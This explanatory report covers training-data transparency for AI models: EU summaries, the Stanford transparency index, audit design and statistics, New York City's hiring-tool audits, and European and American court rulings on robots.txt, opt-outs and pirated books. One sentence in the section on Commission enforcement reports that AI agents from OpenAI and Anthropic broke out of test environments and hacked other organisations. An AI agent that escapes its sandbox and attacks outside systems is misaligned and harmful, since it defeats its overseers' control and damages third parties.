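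In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. He objected to the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The California Department of Justice said it "celebrates this key win" and would keep defending the law (CGTN, 2026). The decision leaves the constitutional questions open, and xAI has appealed (IAPP, 2026).

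### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes an index that awards developers points for disclosure, whether or not a law requires it. The December 2025 edition covered 13 companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven submitted their own reports, and the index team wrote the other six, including those on Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. The edition covers models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, so it predates most of the EU summaries.

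The Foundation Model Transparency Index's data items include how a company acquires data, its largest public sources, and the name of its crawler with the opt-out it follows. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google the point on crawling because Google documents its crawlers and the Google-Extended opt-out. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic the point on acquisition methods for one passage about Claude 4, which lists public web pages, third parties, paid contractors, users who opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself.

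Reviewers who apply the EU template judge such passages more harshly. In Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, Warso and Keller found that similar descriptions published by OpenAI, Google and Mistral in late 2025 fell far short of the required detail. The two verdicts are compatible because a company can earn the index's point by naming its methods, while the template requires it to name particular datasets and sites. A high score on the index's data items therefore doesn't mean a rightsholder can look anything up.

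### What a photographer can learn from a summary

Suppose the photographer also shows the picture of the chair on her own website and wants to know whether OpenAI crawled the site for GPT-6 Astra. The domain field doesn't help, because "general-interest sites" could include almost anything. The crawler's name is more useful, because she can search her server log for GPTBot if her host lets her see the log.

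Older crawler visits are harder to check because OpenAI doesn't name every crawler involved. It gives the collection period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but it was founded in 2015 and announced GPTBot in 2023. Some of the data in this field must therefore have come from another crawler.

Even a complete list of domains would often leave her without an answer:

- If the provider crawled a million domains and hers ranked 150,000th, it would not be among the 100,000 on the list. She could not distinguish this from never having been crawled.
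- The list gives only names of the form example.com. If her portfolio is on a subdomain of a hosting company, she would see the host's name and not her own.
- Pages that the provider took from Common Crawl belong under public datasets, so the list need not include them. She could search Common Crawl for her site if the provider named the release.
- The provider may have found the picture on the marketplace's site. Her own domain would then be missing, although the model trained on her work.

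She can learn more when a model's training data comes from simpler sources. If Bria AI's statement is correct, its model did not learn from a copy of the picture that a crawler found, although somebody else could have licensed the picture to the company. The chair shop's owner can check more with Apertus, because its developers name and link to their large public datasets, which she can search for her product description.

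The Commission recommends that owners whose domains are not on the list be able to ask the provider whether it crawled a particular domain and used protected content from it in training. Answering is voluntary, so providers may refuse.

### How much should remain confidential?

Rightsholders argue that they can't enforce their rights without knowing who used their work, and the stated purpose of the AI Act's training data summary is to help them do so. Open Future, which helped develop the categories in the summary template, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission reduced the detail required. Open Future had proposed precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, but the Commission chose broad ranges.

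Developers reply that finding good data is expensive and that a rival could copy their choices from a detailed list. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports that xAI, in its request to suspend the California law, said enforcement would "gut the AI industry". The developers' argument is a serious one against publishing exact mixtures and filters, which may give a company a real advantage, but it is weaker against publishing a general summary. xAI has since published EU summaries for some of its models, in which, according to Maynard, it answers "yes" to every category of source. The company could respond that these summaries are harmless only because they are so vague.

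A list of domains is more specific than a general summary but less specific than an exact recipe for the training data. It would show rivals where a company got its data, but not which pages it kept or how often it trained on them. It would also help content owners who want to sue, which may be another reason for companies to leave the field vague.

A binding version of the Commission's request procedure would reveal much less to rivals. The provider could require the person asking to prove that they control the domain, as search engines do before showing owners data about their sites. The photographer would learn about her own website, but a rival could not use the procedure to reconstruct the whole list. She would still not find out about the marketplace's copy, because she can't prove control of the marketplace's domain.

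## Outside audits, their design and their results

A photographer can't search an AI company's crawl logs, and the company has commercial reasons not to publish them. An outside auditor could read the logs in confidence and publish only a verdict, as financial auditors do with company accounts.

An auditor needs criteria she can check, such as whether a crawler followed the robots.txt file in force at the time of the crawl, rather than whether the company "uses data responsibly". She also needs independence from the company and access to the evidence. Somebody must publish the result, and a bad result must have consequences, such as a fine. Audit laws often settle only some of these matters. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that New York City's law on hiring tools largely leaves open how auditors get access to a tool, what evidence they collect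 and how they interpret it.

### Auditing a web corpus step by step

An audit of the web data behind a model might run as follows:

1. **Sample the crawl logs.** The auditor, not the company, draws random entries from the crawler's log. To check that the log is complete, she also asks some websites for their server logs and looks for the same visits in the company's log. If the chair shop recorded a visit that the company did not, either the company's log has a gap or somebody else used the crawler's name.
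2. **Compare each entry with the rules in force on that date.** If the company didn't store those rules with the page, the auditor needs an archived copy from about the same day. Shoptet's default refusal, for example, appeared only in late summer 2026, so using a shop's page collected in July may have been acceptable when using the same page collected in October was not.
3. **Trace the samples through filtering.** The auditor follows refused pages forward to see whether the company removed them before training. She also picks documents from the finished training data and follows them back to their source, which can expose material that never passed through the crawler, such as a pirated collection.
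4. **Check the licences.** She reads whether each contract covers AI training and whether the seller held the rights. The chair shop's contract would look valid until she asked the shop for its agreement with the photographer.
5. **Test the model.** Statistical tests and searches for memorised passages may reveal data that the records omit.

An auditor who checks n random entries and finds no violation can be 95 per cent confident that the true violation rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean entries, that limit is 0.1 per cent, so a crawl of 3 billion pages could still contain about 3 million violations.

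A random sample may also miss a problem that affects only a few websites, so an auditor may prefer to follow her suspicions. Ordinary statistics don't allow her to choose each check in the light of the last one and stop when she likes. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, developed a method for this purpose. They designed it for testing how well a model performs, but the arithmetic also works for usage rules. The auditor keeps a running score:

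E = ∏ p(Yₖ; q − δ) / p(Yₖ; q)

Y is 1 if an item passes and 0 if it fails, q is the required pass rate, and δ is how far she suspects the true rate falls below q. Each p is the probability of the observed result at the given pass rate. If every sizeable group of items meets the requirement, the chance that E ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent, whichever groups she examines.

Suppose 99 per cent of pages must comply, and an auditor who suspects a rate of only 90 per cent among sites on one hosting platform draws pages from those sites at random. Each compliant page multiplies E by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, and each violation multiplies it by 0.10/0.01, or 10. Two violations in ten pages bring E to about 47, which is enough to reject the company's claim. But Zhou and colleagues stress that passing a targeted test certifies a system only if the auditor's strategy would eventually have found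 any failing group.

### What each level of access reveals

Few auditors get the access that all five steps require.

| Access | What an auditor can find | What she can't find |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | missing information, contradictions between a company's statements | whether the statements are true |
| Queries to the model | memorised passages, sometimes a planted string | where the company got the text and which rules applied |
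| Internal records | refused pages that the company kept, gaps in lineage, unsuitable licences | data that the company left out of its records |

Even the ledger that Baskaran and colleagues propose can't reveal events that a dishonest company never records. But an employee may know about an unrecorded dataset, and according to Mätzler, the AI Office now has a whistleblower tool.

### Which instruments examine training data

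ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and certification bodies audit companies against it. It includes controls on acquiring data and recording their provenance, although a company may exclude a control with a justification. The certifier examines whether the company has suitable procedures and follows them. A certificate is therefore some evidence that provenance records exist, but it doesn't establish that a particular corpus contains no pages whose owners refused their use.

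The ISO/IEC 5259 series deals more directly with data. It covers data quality for analytics and machine learning, with measures for properties such as accuracy and completeness. But a dataset can be accurate and complete and still contain the photographer's picture without her permission.

The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can request information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details of an evaluation. The Commission may ask for access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure, and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the evaluators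 do.

The regulation's list of what evaluators may access does not mention training data. The Commission could argue that employee-level access includes the data, while a provider could reply that the rules grant access to a model and that its dataset is not part of the model. The Commission could more directly request documents, because the AI Act requires most providers to document where their training data came from and how they filtered it. But it would then see only what the provider hands over, whereas an auditor with access to the logs can choose her own sample.

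The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, supported the draft regulation's broad access powers as a basis for rigorous, independent evaluations. Proposals for auditing frontier companies also concentrate on safety. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification that should withstand deception by the company. They want auditors to use confidential information to check safety and security claims. These auditors might examine training data for dangerous material, but would have no particular reason to ask whether the chair shop had refused to let its content be used for training.

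### How the Commission has used its powers

Copyright was among the first subjects the European Commission asked about. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that in August 2026 the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had contacted developers who had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright, but she did not name them.

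A company that ignores such a request receives another, and the Commission can fine it if it still doesn't answer. Fines for breaching the Act's rules on general-purpose models can reach 3 per cent of annual turnover. Because the Commission can demand an explanation for a missing summary, staying silent is riskier than it would be if disclosure were voluntary.

The best-known cases so far concern the behaviour of AI agents rather than training data. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. As of 6 December, the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

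The AI Office may have too few staff to handle both copyright and such incidents. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law doesn't cover training data, but it is further evidence of how mandatory AI audits work in practice when companies decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

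The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for the audits as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, the students examined the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The team then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, of which 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with vacancies in the city.

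The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might send its notices by email. It might also have decided that the law didn't apply, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties if one gave the score less weight. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether a missing public disclosure is lawful.

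The rate of about 5 per cent can't represent all employers in the city either, because the researchers drew their sample mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates. They also included employers they already knew had published an audit, which may have raised the rate.

Some employers may have withheld bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet auditors told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (*Auditing Work*, 2024) that many hiring tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Publishing a bad ratio could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day. An AI company would face a similar choice if publishing a data audit could give rightsholders evidence for a copyright claim.

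Even the published audits were often weak. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits in 44 reports published up to November 2024. Some auditors had used invented test data, including scores from a random number generator, which cannot show how a tool treats real applicants. Employers can also pool their data with data from other users of the same tool, so readers often could not tell how much of an audit described the employer that published it.

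In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all x unknown applicants belonged to one group. If the tool selected s of that group's n known members, its true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

If 40 of 100 women are selected and the sex of another 20 applicants is unknown, the women's true selection rate could be anywhere from 33 to 50 per cent. If the men's rate stays at 50 per cent, the women's impact ratio is between 0.67 and 1. When the researchers allowed for such extremes, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28 per cent.

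Data auditors should report missing records in the same way. Suppose an auditor samples 1,000 pages, finds 20 that the company used against the site's rules and can't establish the rules for another 300. The violation rate is then between 2 and 32 per cent. If the auditor left out those 300 pages, the reported rate would be under 3 per cent.

New York City's own enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. The city had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of the calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible department.

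The comptroller's staff repeated the city's checks on the same material, so the choice of companies can't explain the difference in results. But the 17 violations are only possible ones, and the comparison doesn't cover employers that published nothing. The city accepted most of the recommendations and promised to handle complaints better and to hold interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

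### Objections to audits, and possible remedies

Wright and colleagues would define the law's scope by what a tool does, so that employers couldn't avoid the law by redescribing the tool's role. The AI Act partly does this for training data, since its summary requirement applies to general-purpose models regardless of how much weight users give their output. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that companies send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them all in one place. They also want old audits to remain available, because some employers had replaced the previous year's report at the same web address.

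A central archive wouldn't help if the auditors were too lenient. Under Local Law 144, the employer chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to please the client. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor who gave "passes" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide experimental evidence that auditors can be made more truthful. Factories there used to choose and pay their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories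 reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Auditors' work may also be harder to recheck in AI, since reconstructing which version of a robots.txt file a crawler retrieved is harder than measuring a chimney's emissions again.

The Commission's rules for evaluating AI models adopt part of this remedy, because the Commission, not the provider, appoints any outside experts. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the two had contracts in at least the previous 12 months. Few people specialise in large AI models, so these checks may exclude some of the best qualified.

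Companies also object that auditors could leak trade secrets. The Commission's experts must keep what they learn confidential and follow security procedures. xAI's complaint about California's disclosure law concerned publication, so confidential access addresses much of it. But confidentiality also means the public has to trust the auditor, so the published verdict should at least give the criteria, the sample size and the number of violations.

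The cost of an audit depends mainly on how much the auditor checks. An auditor can compare 3,000 log entries with archived rules, although the work is laborious, but can't feasibly repeat a training run. Baskaran and colleagues suggest random spot checks for their proposed licensing system, in which an intermediary would fetch 5 per cent of the licensed pages again to verify that publishers had delivered what they reported. A publisher who cheated on one page would have a 95 per cent chance of escaping detection, but one who cheated on 60 pages would have less than a 5 per cent chance (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Spot checks could also reduce the cost of auditing AI companies, if the companies can't predict which records the auditor will choose.

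Audits may certify a company's records without confirming what data it trained on, and this is the hardest objection to answer. A company could keep excellent records of one corpus and train on another, much as some employers met the audit requirement with scores from a random number generator. An auditor could make this harder by drawing the sample from the files the training run actually read. That would require access to the company's training systems, which few companies are likely to grant unless a law or a large customer requires it.

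## Court rulings on usage rules and data records

A court can order a company to hand over records that it would not show an auditor, and the losing side must obey the judgment. But few courts have ruled on usage rules or data records, and some of those decided on other grounds. A ruling is therefore useful evidence only if the usage rule or data record changed the outcome.

### Kneschke v LAION

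The photographer Robert Kneschke offered his photos through the stock-photo agency Bigstock, whose website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". In the second half of 2021, while building LAION-5B, LAION downloaded the agency's preview of one of his photos to check whether it matched its caption. Kneschke sued for an injunction and lost in Hamburg's Regional Court in September 2024 and in its Higher Regional Court in December 2025. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) translates the Federal Court of Justice's summary of the dispute.

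The agency could not have won in either court by relying on its prohibition, because the judges accepted that LAION was doing scientific research, which owners cannot opt out of. The Regional Court considered it enough that LAION had published the dataset free of charge and so made it available to researchers, according to IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024). The Higher Regional Court added that commercial developers' use of the dataset did not change this.

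Both courts nevertheless discussed the general exception, which an owner can opt out of, and disagreed. The Regional Court was inclined to accept the prohibition. According to Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training*, it suggested that ordinary language could be machine-readable if existing technology could detect the reservation. The judges cited the AI Act's phrase "state-of-the-art technologies" and thought it contradictory to let companies build language models under the exception without expecting them to use such models to read a website's terms.

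The Higher Regional Court asked for more. Software has to be able to interpret a reservation as well as detect it, because text and data mining is itself automatic. The court also settled two practical points:

- **Proof.** The owner has to show that the reservation was machine-readable. A developer has to show that it complied with a valid one, according to heise's *AI Training*.
- **Date.** The technology available when the copying took place is what counts, which here meant the second half of 2021. Kneschke had not shown that software could interpret the agency's sentence then.

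The same sentence might therefore be ineffective against a download from 2021 but effective against one from 2026, because current language models can easily read terms of service. Developers can object that these models may still not read them reliably. A program that misjudges one site in a hundred would misjudge 10,000 in a crawl of a million sites. The court did not have to decide what error rate is acceptable.

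Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2* suggests that the Higher Regional Court discussed the opt-out only to make its judgment harder to overturn. In that discussion, the court accepted that an opt-out by the agency could in principle protect Kneschke, so photographers without their own websites can benefit from an opt-out that their agency publishes in the right form.

Kneschke appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, which heard the case on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction, so the remaining question was whether an exception justified it. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption is not data mining, because mining means evaluating large quantities of data. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining. If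 the judges agree with Kneschke's lawyer on this point, LAION loses both exceptions, because both cover only text and data mining. The form of the agency's reservation would then be irrelevant.

Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision. The decision may not end the case, because the judges must refer open questions of EU law to the European Court of Justice.

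### What "machine-readable" means in other courts

In *DPG Media v HowardsHome*, Dutch news publishers sued HowardsHome, a company that collects news for business customers. The publishers' robots.txt files refused several named AI crawlers, including GPTBot, but not HowardsHome's. The Amsterdam District Court held that the files therefore did not reserve the publishers' rights against HowardsHome. It reasoned that the law prescribes no single format for a reservation, but that automated systems must be able to find and process it in practice.

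A Danish court was far more generous in a dispute between the housing site BoligPortal and the data company ReData.

| Court | Signal | Valid reservation? |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Regional Court, September 2024 | ordinary-language ban on bots | probably, but the research exception decided the case |
| Amsterdam District Court, October 2024 | robots.txt naming other companies' crawlers | no |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court, October 2025 | ban on scraping or data mining in a policy on the website | yes |
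| Hamburg Higher Regional Court, December 2025 | the same ban as in the Regional Court | no, not shown to be machine-readable in 2021 |

Wolters Kluwer describes the Danish court as effectively treating any text that is publicly online as machine-readable. This is hard to reconcile with the Copyright Directive, which gives machine-readable means as an example of an appropriate reservation for online content, because the phrase would add nothing if all online text qualified. However, the stricter reading disadvantages artists and shop owners who can write a reservation on their page but can't edit robots.txt.

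Neither the Dutch nor the Danish case concerned AI training, and courts of first instance decided both. Only the EU Court of Justice can make an interpretation of EU law binding in every member state.

### robots.txt before American judges

American copyright law has no opt-out for text and data mining, so the publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had violated section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt files. Section 1201 forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. A measure does this if, like a password, it requires visitors to apply some information, process or treatment, with the owner's authority, to gain access.

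In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim in New York. He compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which does not control access to the lawn. A crawler that ignores the file gets the page by requesting it like anyone else, so it has nothing to circumvent. His reasoning matches the wording of the robots.txt standard.

The signal did not affect this claim, but the ruling is narrow. It left Ziff Davis's copyright infringement claims in place, and a publisher might still use the file as evidence that a company knew the publisher objected.

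Even a real barrier may not be enough to support a claim. In July 2026 another American judge dismissed Google's claims under the same Act against SerpApi, a company that scrapes search results. According to *Google Lost Its Scraping Case* (Manic, 2026), the judge reasoned that an anti-bot wall guarding advertising revenue is not copyright protection. A shop that blocks crawlers to save bandwidth could face the same objection, so a login that protects the photographs themselves would be a safer basis for a claim.

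### Bartz v Anthropic and the pirate libraries' catalogues

Records of where files came from had a much larger effect in *Bartz v Anthropic*. Three authors sued Anthropic in California. The evidence showed that the company had bought and scanned millions of printed books and had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate collections, including Books3, Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror.

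In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on the books was fair use, and so was its scanning of the copies it had purchased. But he refused to excuse the pirated copies it had kept as a permanent general library, whether or not it later trained on them. Two files with the same text could therefore have a different legal status depending on how the company had acquired them, and a test on the finished model could not reveal that difference.

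Records also determined who could claim. To let the authors sue on behalf of others, the judge needed a workable way to identify the books. Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror had catalogues with titles and identifiers such as ISBNs, so he certified a class for these two. He left out Books3 because its metadata were poorer. Each book also needed an ISBN or its Amazon equivalent, and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. The final list had 482,460 works, about 7 per cent of the number of files. Duplicates explain part of the difference, but authors also received nothing for books that had never been registered.

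Anthropic settled because the list of works was so long. American law sets damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the upper end reserved for wilful infringement. For the 482,460 works listed, that is between $362 million and $72 billion. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,100 per listed work before costs, and to destroy the pirated files. The agreement covers past conduct and does not license future training.

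A settlement sets no precedent, and Alsup's ruling on fair use does not bind other judges. The ruling also gives little guidance on the open web, because Anthropic took material from known pirate sites, whereas a photograph of a chair on a marketplace's page looks like any other lawfully published picture.

### Lyrics as evidence in GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, which manages rights for composers and songwriters in Germany, had no access to OpenAI's training records, so it used ChatGPT's outputs as evidence in its case against the company. In response to simple requests, ChatGPT had produced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, in some cases with errors. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It compared the outputs with the lyrics in the training data and concluded that texts of that length and complexity could not match by chance. Zhang and colleagues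 give the same reason for accepting extracted text as evidence that a model was trained on it.

The court then held, as a matter of law, that lyrics a user can extract with a simple prompt are fixed in the model's parameters, and that this fixation is a reproduction. The judges reasoned that the exception for text and data mining covers copies made to analyse a work, but that memorising a song goes beyond analysis. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the owner opted out, because the exception doesn't apply. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in the answers.

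The ruling was not final when the court issued it. Unlike popular lyrics, many works appear on only a few websites, and the court's reasoning is hard to extend to them. For example, a photographer has no comparable evidence if the model can't reproduce the picture.

### Like Company v Google

The first generative AI case at the EU Court of Justice is mainly about grounding. The claimant, Like Company, runs free Hungarian news sites funded by advertising. It claims that Google's chatbot (Bard, later renamed Gemini) infringed its rights between June 2023 and May 2024. It relies on the press publishers' right, a separate right that covers the online use of press publications, rather than on copyright. Its example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton.

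As of early December 2026, the judges were still deliberating. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists a hearing in March and the opinion of Advocate General Maciej Szpunar on 3 November. An advocate general proposes a solution that the judges can reject.

In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) considers the questions on training hypothetical because, according to a heading in the contents list, "Nothing supports the assumption that Like Company's articles were used" for training. A publisher can hardly supply evidence of such use unless the developer discloses its sources. Szpunar would not answer the questions, also because training is not an online use of a press publication. He adds, partly as a provisional view, that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training.

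The Advocate General would protect publishers against chatbot answers in two situations, according to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The first is when the chatbot accesses an article unlawfully, in particular by circumventing an effective technical measure. The second is when its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original, but the facts themselves remain free to use. He would hold the provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible, effective measures against them.

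The dolphin example probably fails this test. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Gemini's summary described a 25-metre pool and quoted worried critics, neither of which appeared in the article. An answer with many invented details may harm the publisher, but it doesn't copy much of the article.

The press release gives a paywall as its example of an effective measure and does not mention robots.txt, but the opinion discusses the file in connection with consent. Google argued that a publisher who leaves articles open implicitly agrees to their use. Szpunar rejects this, partly because blocking the relevant bots may affect how a site appears in search engines. If the judges follow him, the absence of a restriction in robots.txt will not count as permission for an assistant to reuse an article's wording.

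Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, finds the opinion inconsistent on this point, because eight paragraphs later Szpunar writes that publishers have a strong bargaining position since chatbots need their articles. Schrepel argues that a publisher is in a weak position if it must give up search traffic to withhold its articles, while a chatbot provider that loses one publisher can use another. This criticism is sound for any crawler that serves both search and chatbots. It applies less to the Gemini app today, since a site can refuse grounding there through Google-Extended and stay in Google Search.

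### What publishers and developers can rely on

European judges have so far read the exception for text and data mining broadly. The Hamburg courts applied it to building a dataset, and the Budapest Court of Appeal to large-scale scraping and indexing, as Oxford Law Blogs (2025) reports. Szpunar would extend it to training. The Munich ruling concerns the text that remains in a model after training, while the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg expressly confined itself to the steps before training. The two German rulings can therefore both be right, even though the Munich ruling seems to depart from the broad reading.

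An EU publisher is safest with a rights reservation that is in a format software already parses and that addresses all crawlers, not just named ones. The publisher should keep dated copies, because it may have to prove years later what reservation was on its site on a given day. A sentence in the terms of service is free to add and may also count as a reservation for recent copying, but the publisher can't depend on it.

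A developer in the EU can defend collecting openly accessible pages under the text and data mining exception if it found no valid reservation of rights and has kept a record of the usage rules in place at each download to prove it. The exception may not protect the developer if its model reproduces the works.

Under Stein's ruling, publishers in the United States have no circumvention claim based on robots.txt. Timely copyright registration helps them more, as the *Bartz* class shows. Developers have some legal support for training on books they bought, but a favorable ruling on training does not excuse getting books from a pirated source. Developers therefore need purchase and download records to distinguish purchased copies from pirated ones.

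These cases all concern events from before anyone had proposed `Content-Usage` or Kelley's training token. LAION's download dates from 2021, Anthropic's pirated copies from 2021 and 2022, and Like Company's complaint covers events up to May 2024. None of these courts had to decide whether a refusal that Shoptet or Cloudflare sets by default expresses the owner's will, or whether an opt-out on the photographer's own site protects the marketplace's copy. Wolters Kluwer points out that judges can assess past facts against past technology but can't write the shared vocabulary that crawlers need, a limit that more cases won't remove.
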